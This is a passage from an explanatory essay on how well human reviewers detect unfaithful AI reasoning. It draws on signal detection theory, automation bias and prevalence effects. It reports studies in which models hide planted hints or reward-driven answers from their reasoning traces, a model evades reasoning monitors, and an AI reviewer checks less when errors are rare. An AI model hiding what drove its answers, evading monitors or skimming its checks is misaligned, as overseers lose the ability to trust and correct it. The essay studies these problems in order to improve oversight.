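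Before the session with AI advice, the researchers told one group to be cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. They told the other group that the AI generally did well and that they should make use of it. According to the paper's abstract, the sceptical instruction worsened performance, but the difference was negligible. Advice raised *d*′ by 0.85 in the sceptical group and by 0.89 in the other, with overlapping margins of error. The sceptical instruction seemed to improve performance in one of the four experiments and worsen it in another that used the same shapes.

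The instruction hardly changed the criterion either. The sceptical group went against 55.8% of the wrong advice and 14.9% of the right advice, compared with 54.0% and 14.1% in the other group. If going against advice counts as flagging it, *d*′ was about 1.2 in both groups, and *c* was 0.45 with the instruction and 0.49 without it. Going against advice only approximates flagging it, because participants were classifying images and could contradict the advice without having judged it.

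The experiment was a weak test of scepticism because participants read the instruction only once, and the researchers had told both groups that the AI could make errors. Peters and Scharlau mention another study in which a disclaimer stayed on screen throughout and did reduce over-reliance.

More intensive training can shift the criterion, but often without improving sensitivity. *Bad News* is an online game meant to teach people to recognise misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the existing experiments and found that, in all but two cases, players became readier to call news false but no better at telling true news from false. In one online sample of about 14,000 people, the game's effect was 0.40 standard deviations on response bias and 0.17 on sensitivity, although that study had no control group. *Mixed News about the Bad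 News Game* also found a shift in response bias with little or no effect on sensitivity.

General warnings about unfaithful explanations may increase both hits and false alarms, as Adebayo and colleagues' warning about shortcuts may have done. That could still be an improvement if misses are much more harmful than false alarms.

### The costs of each error

The formula for the best cutoff, β, takes these costs into account. When both bell curves have the same width, the best criterion follows from β and the reviewer's sensitivity:

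*c*<sub>best</sub> = ln β / *d*′

If half of the explanations are unfaithful and a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, β is 1/3 and its logarithm is about −1.1. A reviewer with a *d*′ of 2 should then use a criterion of −0.55, which flags 94% of the unfaithful explanations and 33% of the faithful ones. For a reviewer with a *d*′ of 0.5, which is typical of the science experiment, the best criterion is −2.2, which flags 99% of the unfaithful explanations and 97% of the faithful ones. If a false alarm were three times as bad as a miss, the same reviewer should flag about 3% of the unfaithful explanations and 1% of the faithful ones.

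A reviewer with low sensitivity therefore gains little from a moderate criterion unless missing an unfaithful explanation and flagging a faithful one are about equally harmful. Otherwise, flagging everything or nothing works almost as well as reading the explanations. Correcting the reviewer's bias can reduce the harm from errors, but it can't make up for low sensitivity.

Reviewers may also have different incentives from the organisation that employs them. A reviewer who raises a false alarm may delay other people's work and have to defend the decision. Missing an unfaithful explanation will often have no consequences for the reviewer because nobody finds out, especially if the answer was right. These incentives raise the reviewer's criterion even if the organisation would prefer more flags. Unfaithful explanations may also be rare, which would raise the organisation's best criterion too.

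In Palod and colleagues' experiment, half of the answers were wrong and the two kinds of error cost participants the same, so the best criterion was zero. The trace group's criterion was 0.4. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of zero, the group would have caught 61% of the wrong answers instead of 45%, but its false-alarm rate would have risen from 24% to 39%. Its accuracy would have improved by only about one percentage point, worth roughly two cents per person over the session, so participants had almost no financial reason to change their criterion. The change would matter more to an organisation that cared mainly about misses, because it would catch 16 more of every 100 wrong answers.

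## How relying on the system reduces checking

Reviewers can also miss an unfaithful explanation because they don't read it carefully. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's output instead of doing one's own checking. It is easy to mistake for a high criterion, because both lead to fewer flags. But a reviewer with a high criterion weighs the evidence before accepting the explanation, while one affected by automation bias gathers less evidence and so judges less well at any criterion.

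Suppose reviewer A from the earlier example comes to trust the system, reads only half of the explanations and approves the rest without reading them. A's hit rate and false-alarm rate would both halve.

| | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reading everything | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| B, reading everything with a stricter cutoff | 40% | 15% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| A, reading half | 30% | 15% | 0.51 | 0.78 |

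A now raises as many false alarms as B but catches fewer unfaithful explanations. Flagging more readily would help A much less than B, because A leaves half of the unfaithful explanations unread and cannot catch those. A's measured criterion has also risen to 0.78, although A judges the explanations they read exactly as before. Someone who saw only A's detection and false-alarm rates would think A had become very reluctant to flag.

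Skimming also makes reviewers worse at telling unfaithful explanations from faithful ones. If an explanation contains *n* independent clues, and each separates the two kinds by δ standard deviations, a reviewer who weighs them all has a sensitivity (*d*′) of δ√*n*. A reviewer who uses only a quarter of the clues has half that sensitivity.

### Complacency and attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) brought together research on complacency and automation bias. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the task requires. Automation bias affects people who use decision aids, and it leads to errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the aid didn't point it out, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice. A reviewer who overlooks a hint because the reasoning trace never mentions it makes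 something like an error of omission, and one who accepts an invented reason makes something like an error of commission.

Parasuraman and Manzey trace both problems to attention. Complacency appears when people are doing several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one. Past reliability also contributes, because each time people skip a check without harm, the next check seems less necessary. A visible failure can interrupt this cycle, but an unfaithful explanation seldom causes one when the answer is right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. It also cites evidence that complacency is more likely when the system doesn't explain its behaviour.

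Expertise and training give only partial protection. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and practice alone did not remove it. Automation bias also persisted despite training and instructions. This may be partly because people can look at contradictory information without taking it in, so making them open every document would not guarantee that they used the contents.

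### How much of an explanation people read

Few studies of explanations record how closely people read them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, examined this after noticing that their participants were surprisingly quick. The 283 people in the analysis each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice from a table of data, saw an AI's suggestion, and made a final choice. Most participants also saw which data had most influenced the suggestion, shown as highlights in the table, a bar chart or text.

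In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on this second stage. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the plainly wrong option, and 87% of those tested did not do so. Some may have read the instruction and refused to give a wrong answer, and the researchers concede that they hid it too well. But every participant shown that explanation had already chosen the same answer as the AI, so they had little reason to read on.

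This makes unfaithfulness harder to detect, because people are least likely to read the explanations for answers they already accept. Belief bias also makes reviewers slower to flag these explanations when they do read them. The study measured only how participants handled right and wrong suggestions. The highlights in the table were unfaithful, because the researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance and worked out the supporting data afterwards, but participants weren't asked to judge whether they were faithful.

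Longer explanations took more time without clearly improving judgement. When given the written explanation, participants with no experience of AI switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% of cases where it was wrong and they were right. Participants with experience of AI switched in 51.1% and 36.9% of these cases, respectively.

### Wrong advice with an explanation

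Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran five experiments in which 1,403 students and human-resources employees acted as recruiters. Each participant judged whether 16 applicants met the criteria for a job, which half of them did. Some participants worked alone, and others saw advice that was right 75% of the time. In the first two experiments, the advice supposedly came from either a colleague or an AI. In the other three, it came from an AI, with or without an explanation.

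The results can be used to compare two simple explanations of how wrong advice affects participants' judgments. The first is that participants follow some of the advice without checking it and judge the remaining applicants as well as they would alone. The second is that they read every résumé equally well but lean towards the advised verdict (a criterion shift). Fitting each explanation to the accuracy without advice and with wrong advice gives a prediction of accuracy with right advice.

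| Participants | No advice | Wrong advice | Right advice | Predicted by unchecked advice | Predicted by criterion shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 45 seconds per résumé | 68.2% | 57.6% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 77.4% |
| Employees, 45 seconds | 68.2% | 55.9% | 71.4% | 74.0% | 78.8% |
| Students, 60 seconds, some with heat maps | 70.6% | 61.1% | 78.4% | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Students, no time limit, some with heat maps | 72.7% | 62.1% | 76.9% | 76.6% | 81.5% |
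| Students, some with charts | 72.0% | 63.0% | 76.9% | 75.6% | 79.9% |

The first account fits the results better in four of the five experiments. Under this account, participants needed to follow only 13 to 18% of the advice unchecked to produce a drop of around ten points. The better fit is modest evidence for reduced checking, since the figures contain sampling error and participants could have done some of what each account describes.

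The explanations had no statistically significant effect on whether participants decided correctly after wrong advice. The heat maps multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.26 when participants had a minute per résumé and by 0.75 when they had unlimited time. The charts, which showed how fully an applicant met each criterion, multiplied the odds by 1.07. But the charts did make participants more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong.

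The AI in these experiments was fictional, so there was no underlying process for its explanations to describe faithfully. Cecil and colleagues measured whether people overruled wrong advice but did not ask them whether the explanations were genuine.

In a trial with clinicians, the explanations did reveal what was wrong with the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, showed hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without help, to set a baseline, and six with an AI's predictions. Three of those six predictions came from a deliberately biased model. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to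 see the predictions with explanatory heat maps and 231 to see the predictions alone.

| | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

In the trial, clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73%, and it fell by eleven points when they used the biased model. Adding heat maps recovered only about two of those points, which could be due to chance. Yet *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan article about the trial, reports that the heat maps marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw that the AI had diagnosed pneumonia from the patient's bones had good reason to ignore it.

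The trial measured diagnoses, so its results don't show whether clinicians overlooked the heat maps or looked at them without seeing the problem. Either way, the result is discouraging for oversight that depends on explanations, because these heat maps correctly showed the model's fault. If they had unfaithfully highlighted the lungs, the clinicians would have had even less evidence of the fault.

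Heat maps add little to accuracy even when the AI is mostly right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The second increase was not significant.

### Professionals given flawed advice by language models

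Trials with language models have found similar harm from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

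Those doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received unaltered recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 points. Since only half of the recommendations contained errors, the drop on those cases was probably about 28 points. It may have been greater for the doctors who used the advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Twenty hours of training was not enough to protect the doctors from the flawed advice. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether that advice left them worse off than no advice.

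*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a later trial in which 72 trained doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal may have prompted them to check the doubtful cases, or they may have trusted it instead of ChatGPT.

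Citing sources can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI assistant that cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer, which makes it possible to compare their decisions in cases where they had disagreed with the assistant.

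| Physician's view of the sources | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Gave up a wrong answer for right advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the advice | 8 of 23 | 93 of 121 |
| None supports it | 23 of 25 | 17 of 50 |

If keeping one's own answer counts as flagging the advice, *c* was about 0.6 when a source seemed to support the advice and −0.9 when none did. Sensitivity was 0.3 with apparent support and 1.0 without it, but there were so few cases that this difference could be due to chance. The values are also rough because the hits come from questions the physician had answered correctly and the false alarms from questions they had got wrong.

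The physicians had to assess every source, so their trust was not blind. Apparent support was also a useful sign, since the assistant was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of the others. It misled them when wrong answers seemed well supported. Chanda and colleagues did not randomise apparent support, so those answers may also have been harder to refute. They note that a model's answer may not reflect the sources it cites, which would make the citation unfaithful, but the physicians judged only whether a source fitted the answer.

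Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

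Spitzer and colleagues' data on wrong diagnoses only weakly support their belief that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. Radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time when it came with almost no explanation. The rate was much higher, at 63.3 to 80.0%, when the model gave a list of five possible diagnoses, perhaps because a list looks complete and discourages people from considering others.

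The model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, so some of the step-by-step format's advantage came from better advice. Its advantage over the other formats remained in an analysis that adjusted for this difference in accuracy. The advantage was not significant in the cases where all formats were equally right or wrong, but that comparison leaves out the cases where the format could matter most.

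In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists accepted right diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the step-by-step reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time when it contained errors. The study classed explanations by correctness, not faithfulness, and the radiologists' task was to diagnose the patient. But if people accept right answers just as often when the stated reasons are wrong, they are unlikely to reject those answers because the reasons are unfaithful.

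Some studies report very low rates of automation bias, partly because they calculate the rate over all cases, including those in which the AI was right. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists were misled by a wrong AI output in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so pathologists were misled in about 10% of the cases in which it was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue samples, or 7%, but that total also includes assessments that came with correct advice. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, though it made the resulting errors larger.

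### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain, so not checking is often a reasonable choice. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people may as well ignore it.

In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw an explanation that highlighted the AI's route, so they could spot a wrong answer by looking for a place where the route crossed a wall. When the maze was hard, this explanation made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Explanations that took more effort to read helped less. People also relied less on wrong advice when they stood to earn more for a correct answer, which suggests that overreliance is not a fixed defect of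 attention.

The choice can be written as a comparison. Let *p* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *L*<sub>miss</sub> the cost of accepting a wrong one, *L*<sub>FA</sub> the cost of rejecting a right one, and *k* the cost of a check. For someone who would otherwise accept everything, and who acts on the result of each check, checking is worthwhile if

*pH* *L*<sub>miss</sub> − (1 − *p*)*F* *L*<sub>FA</sub> > *k*

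Suppose a quarter of the outputs are wrong, and accepting a wrong output or rejecting a correct one loses ten minutes. A person whose checks have a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% saves an average of 2.25 − 0.75 = 1.5 minutes per output, so a check is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. With reviewer A's rates of 60% and 30%, checking loses an average of 0.75 minutes per output (1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75), even before counting the time the check takes.

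The personnel experiments fit this account in one respect. Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had followed all of the AI's advice, and no group did quite that well on average. Judged by accuracy alone, they relied on the AI too little. But an employer who wanted them to catch the AI's mistakes would not judge them by accuracy alone, and neither would the applicants the AI wrongly rejected.

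Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation looks like. This would explain why the charts failed in the personnel study. A green bar indicated that an applicant met a criterion, but participants still had to read the résumé to check.

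The two accounts are largely compatible. Skipping checks on a reliable system while busy with other work may be a sensible use of attention, and Parasuraman and Manzey's cycle describes how people might learn to do it. The accounts differ over people who do look at contradictory evidence. If reviewers skip checks only to save effort, those who look should make good use of what they see, whereas on the attentional account they may look without taking it in. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial may be an example of this, but confirming it would require a record of what they looked at. The effort-saving account also assumes that people have some idea of how often the system is wrong, and reviewers of explanations rarely find out what they missed.

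### Whether faithfulness can be cheap to check

A reader can verify the maze answer by checking that the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but this check doesn't show how the AI found the answer. A system that had memorised the exit could draw a valid route afterwards, and its unfaithful explanation would pass. Likewise, the textbook derivation can correctly show that the triangle's perimeter is 30 cm even if the AI didn't use it to find the answer. A reader who has confirmed the answer also has less reason to keep checking.

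An explanation can make some tests easier by giving reviewers a specific claim to check, even though it cannot establish its own faithfulness. If the explanation for a rejected loan application is the applicant's income, a reviewer can raise the income, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. This takes only one extra query, but the result may be hard to interpret if several reasons were each enough for the rejection.

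Omissions are harder to detect because the explanation doesn't indicate which facts to change. If a reviewer can think of 20 other facts that might have influenced the decision, testing them one at a time takes 20 more queries, and testing combinations takes many more. The reviewer could still miss an influence they never thought of.

Designers can avoid part of this problem by making the answer depend on the explanation. For example, a model can write a short program, and a separate interpreter that sees nothing else can run it to produce the answer. The reviewer then knows that the program is a faithful account of how the answer was calculated. But a hint in the prompt may still have led the model to write a program that returns a particular answer, and the reviewer cannot rule this out by reading the program.

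## How the rarity of unfaithful explanations affects detection

Reviewers who skip checks may be responding sensibly to how seldom checks find anything, which depends on the base rate of unfaithful explanations. The base rate also affects the *positive predictive value* of a reviewer's flags, which is the share of flagged explanations that are unfaithful. A reviewer with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate in two jobs can be right about most flags in one and almost none in the other if the base rates differ.

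### Measured rates of unfaithfulness

Published rates of unfaithful explanations range from almost zero to almost 100%, mainly because researchers have measured different things. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests of two early reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. As in Young's experiment, the researchers counted only answers that a planted hint had influenced. Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. Explanations that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings their explanations disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

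Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for naturally occurring unfaithfulness. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite answers and asked each question ten times.

In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and separately whether the salt flat is south of the river. In a larger set of runs, it answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200. In one explanation, it correctly placed the river in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat in the Southern. But the model also answered no to the second question 126 times out of 200, once arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. As with the walking puzzle, an overseer can see the problem only by comparing the two explanations.

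Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on similar questions, and the right answer to the question it answered less accurately went against that leaning. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini.

Reviewers read explanations one at a time, so a rate for pairs of questions has to be converted to a rate per explanation. In a pair that meets the conditions, the model gets at least five of the ten answers to the less accurate question wrong. If only those wrong answers have unfaithful explanations, they make up between a quarter and a half of the pair's 20 explanations, so about 3 to 7% of GPT-4o-mini's explanations would be unfaithful. The figure could be higher, because the same leaning may have produced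 some of the right answers too. It could be lower if the wording of a question changes which facts a model recalls, since the explanation might then be honest. Arcuschin and colleagues doubt that this accounts for most cases, partly because they found traces of the leaning in the models' activations before the reasoning began.

Even a single model's rate of unfaithful explanations can vary widely with the type of hint. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful hints. These figures don't directly measure unfaithfulness, because a model can mention a hint it rejects, or solve a puzzle without needing the hint. But R1 rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint, so the hints did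 affect its behaviour.

| What the researchers counted | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Used hints that the trace left out, all types | 75% | 61% |
| The same, for hints such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access | 59% | 81% |
| Harmful hints in logic puzzles that the trace left out | – | 5.4% |
| Helpful hints in logic puzzles that the trace left out | – | over 98% |
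| Inconsistent pairs of ordinary comparison questions | 0.04% | 0.37% |

The high and low figures are compatible. If each answer has at most one hidden influence worth reporting, the base rate is the share of answers with such an influence multiplied by how often their explanations omit it. If one answer in 15 depended on something like a hint and the model omitted it 75% of the time, 5% of all explanations would be unfaithful. The hint experiments measure only the omission rate. The share of answers with a hidden influence depends on what users put in their prompts and which shortcuts the model has learned.

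In Young's 2026 tests of 12 models, the models failed to acknowledge the hint in 17% to 30% of the reasoning traces where a hint had driven the answer, depending on the classifier. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra gives no comparable rate. OpenAI found that the model could evade monitors that read its reasoning, but mostly in tests where it had been told to try. Such tests show what a model can hide but give little idea of how often it does so in ordinary work.

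### The dispute over these rates

The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that people read too much into this research. Nobody knows the full process by which a language model reaches an answer, so researchers use an easier test: whether the answer depends on anything besides the reasoning trace. A trace can fail that test and still be accurate. If a question is easy, the model may reach the answer before it writes anything, and the trace and the answer may both reflect that earlier reasoning.

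The essay is most persuasive about experiments that alter a model's reasoning trace and check whether the answer changes to match. It compares the model to someone whose voice an experimenter controls. The person hears themselves say that everyone in France speaks Italian, regains control, and has to finish a sentence about the main language of Paris. "French" is the truthful ending, but the experimenter would score it as unfaithful because it doesn't match the earlier statement.

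This objection doesn't apply to planted hints, because the model writes the whole trace. When a model switches to the hinted answer and gives unrelated reasons, it has left out the influence that decided its answer. The essay also points out that people leave many influences out of their own explanations, which is a fair point about minor influences. This affects the base rate, because a reviewer who expected explanations to mention every influence would count almost all of them as unfaithful, while one who cared only about improper influences might count very few.

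Anthropic lists similar limits to its own results. The hints were contrived, the questions were multiple-choice, and the tasks were easy enough that the models didn't need to write out their reasoning. A harder task could plausibly force a model to reveal what it is doing, but the experiments give this idea little support so far, since the models tended to be less faithful on the harder questions.

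### How often a flag is right

Reviewer A from the earlier example flags 60% of unfaithful explanations and 30% of faithful ones. The table shows A's results for 1,000 explanations at different base rates of unfaithfulness.

| Base rate | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Flags that are right | Passed explanations that are unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 450 | 300 | 75 | 86% | 63% |
| 50% | 300 | 200 | 150 | 67% | 36% |
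| 5% | 30 | 20 | 285 | 10% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 6 | 4 | 297 | 2% | 0.6% |

A's ability is the same in every row. A is twice as likely to flag an unfaithful explanation as a faithful one, so a flag from A doubles the odds that an explanation is unfaithful. At a base rate of 5%, a flag raises the odds from 1:19 to 2:19, a probability of about 10%.

At this base rate, half of the flags would be right only if the hit rate were 19 times the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who caught 60% of unfaithful explanations could then flag only about 3% of faithful ones, which requires a *d*′ of 2.1. Reviewer B, who is as sensitive as A but stricter, would be right on 12% of flags. Reviewer C, whose *d*′ is 1.26, would be right on 27%.

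In plain accuracy, A would even do worse at this base rate (69.5%) than someone who approved everything unread (95%).

An organisation also can't learn the base rate by counting A's flags. A flags 31.5% of explanations when 5% are unfaithful and 30.3% when 1% are. Even if the organisation knew A's hit and false-alarm rates exactly, it would need about 6,000 explanations for the 1.2-point difference in flag rates to reach two standard errors. If it took the flags at face value, it would think in both cases that nearly a third of its explanations were unfaithful.

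### The best cutoff when unfaithful explanations are rare

The formula for the best cutoff, β, comes from comparing expected gains and losses. Suppose an explanation arouses a level of suspicion *x*. If it is unfaithful, flagging it gains the value of a hit, *V*<sub>hit</sub>, and avoids the cost of a miss, *C*<sub>miss</sub>. If it is faithful, flagging it loses the value of a correct acceptance, *V*<sub>CR</sub>, and adds the cost of a false alarm, *C*<sub>FA</sub>. The reviewer should flag it when the expected gain is at least as large as the expected loss:

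*P*(unfaithful | *x*) × (*V*<sub>hit</sub> + *C*<sub>miss</sub>) ≥ *P*(faithful | *x*) × (*V*<sub>CR</sub> + *C*<sub>FA</sub>)

Applying Bayes' rule to this gives Douer and Meyer's formula, in which β is the odds that an explanation is faithful, multiplied by (*V*<sub>CR</sub> + *C*<sub>FA</sub>) / (*V*<sub>hit</sub> + *C*<sub>miss</sub>), with costs written as positive numbers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to people who check an AI's work.

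If the two bell curves have the same width and peak at −*d*′/2 and +*d*′/2, the logarithm of the ratio between their heights at *x* is *d*′*x*. The best criterion is the point where this equals ln β, so *x* = ln β / *d*′.

At a base rate of 5%, if misses and false alarms matter equally, β is 19 and its logarithm is 2.94. With A's *d*′ of 0.78, the best criterion, *c*, is about 3.8. A reviewer using that cutoff would flag only about one in every 3,000 unfaithful explanations, so the best policy is to flag almost nothing. A neutral cutoff (*c* = 0) is best only if a miss matters 19 times as much as a false alarm.

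Acting on A's actual flags is worthwhile only if a miss is between 9.5 and 33 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, the organisation would lose less by ignoring A and passing every explanation, and above it, by treating every explanation as suspect. At a base rate of 1%, the range rises to between 50 and 173 times. These figures don't account for A's time.

Some oversight may well fall within this range, because the harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only leads someone to run the model again without a suspicious line in the prompt, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. If a flag blocks a loan or a medical decision, a false alarm does much more harm, and such a low share of correct flags would be hard to justify.

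### Why people miss rare targets

When targets are rare, people require more evidence before reporting one, usually without calculating. They therefore miss a larger share of the targets, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts that the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained a target as when 50% did.

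The effect could come from a shift in the criterion or a loss of sensitivity. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) found that sensitivity (*d*′) stayed the same as prevalence changed. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they called an item a target, and they gave up searching sooner when they hadn't found one.

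The largest review so far, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), supports the first of these changes. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professional searchers did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and Caruso and colleagues could obtain data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

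The best evidence from real work comes from breast-cancer screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. About 1% of the cases that the 14 radiologists read during that time had cancer. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

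| Setting | Cancers missed | False alarms | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |

The last two columns, calculated from the error rates, suggest that the radiologists were both stricter and less sensitive in the clinic. If their criterion alone had changed, the higher miss rate should have come with a false-alarm rate of about 10% instead of 20%. The drop in sensitivity could be due to chance, since each mammogram had only one reader in the clinic. Evans and colleagues also acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence.

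The radiologists shifted their criterion by about 0.4, much less than the 2.6 or so that the formula would have justified for a change in prevalence from 50% to 1% if the stakes had been the same in both settings. In the clinic, they acted as though missing a cancer were about 80 times as bad as a false alarm, which may be reasonable. Whether a higher miss rate for rare targets is a mistake therefore depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

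Some of these misses come from haste or inattention rather than considered judgement. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people respond faster when targets are rare and can easily avoid many of the resulting misses. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found something similar in an AI reviewer. A Claude model checked drafts for planted wrong figures, and the researchers told it how often drafts contained one. It looked up fewer figures when errors were rarer. In all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the error, so its extra misses came from checking less.

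Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the prevalence effect to mind wandering. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T on either 10% or 50% of screens, and regularly reported whether their minds had wandered. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered. The evidence that this explains the prevalence effect is mixed. For screens with a target, two of the three analyses favoured a model in which rarity affected neither accuracy nor mind wandering, and such a model can't show that rarity causes misses by making people's minds wander. Dewis and colleagues also conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect.

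The rarity of each *type* of target also seems to matter. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs examined millions of searches in a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Unfaithful explanations also come in many types. They may conceal a copied hint, a leaning towards yes, or the influence of a fact about an applicant. Reviewers might learn to spot the common types and keep missing the rare ones, even if unfaithfulness were fairly frequent overall.

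### When rarity makes people flag more

Other experiments have found the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. They did so even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to keep their standard constant.

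In another of their experiments, which is closer to reviewing explanations, participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. After the first 96, some participants saw fewer unethical proposals, and by the end they were rejecting ambiguous ones that they would probably have allowed at the start. If reviewers of explanations reacted the same way, they would flag faithful explanations more often when unfaithful ones became rarer, and might not notice that the system had improved.

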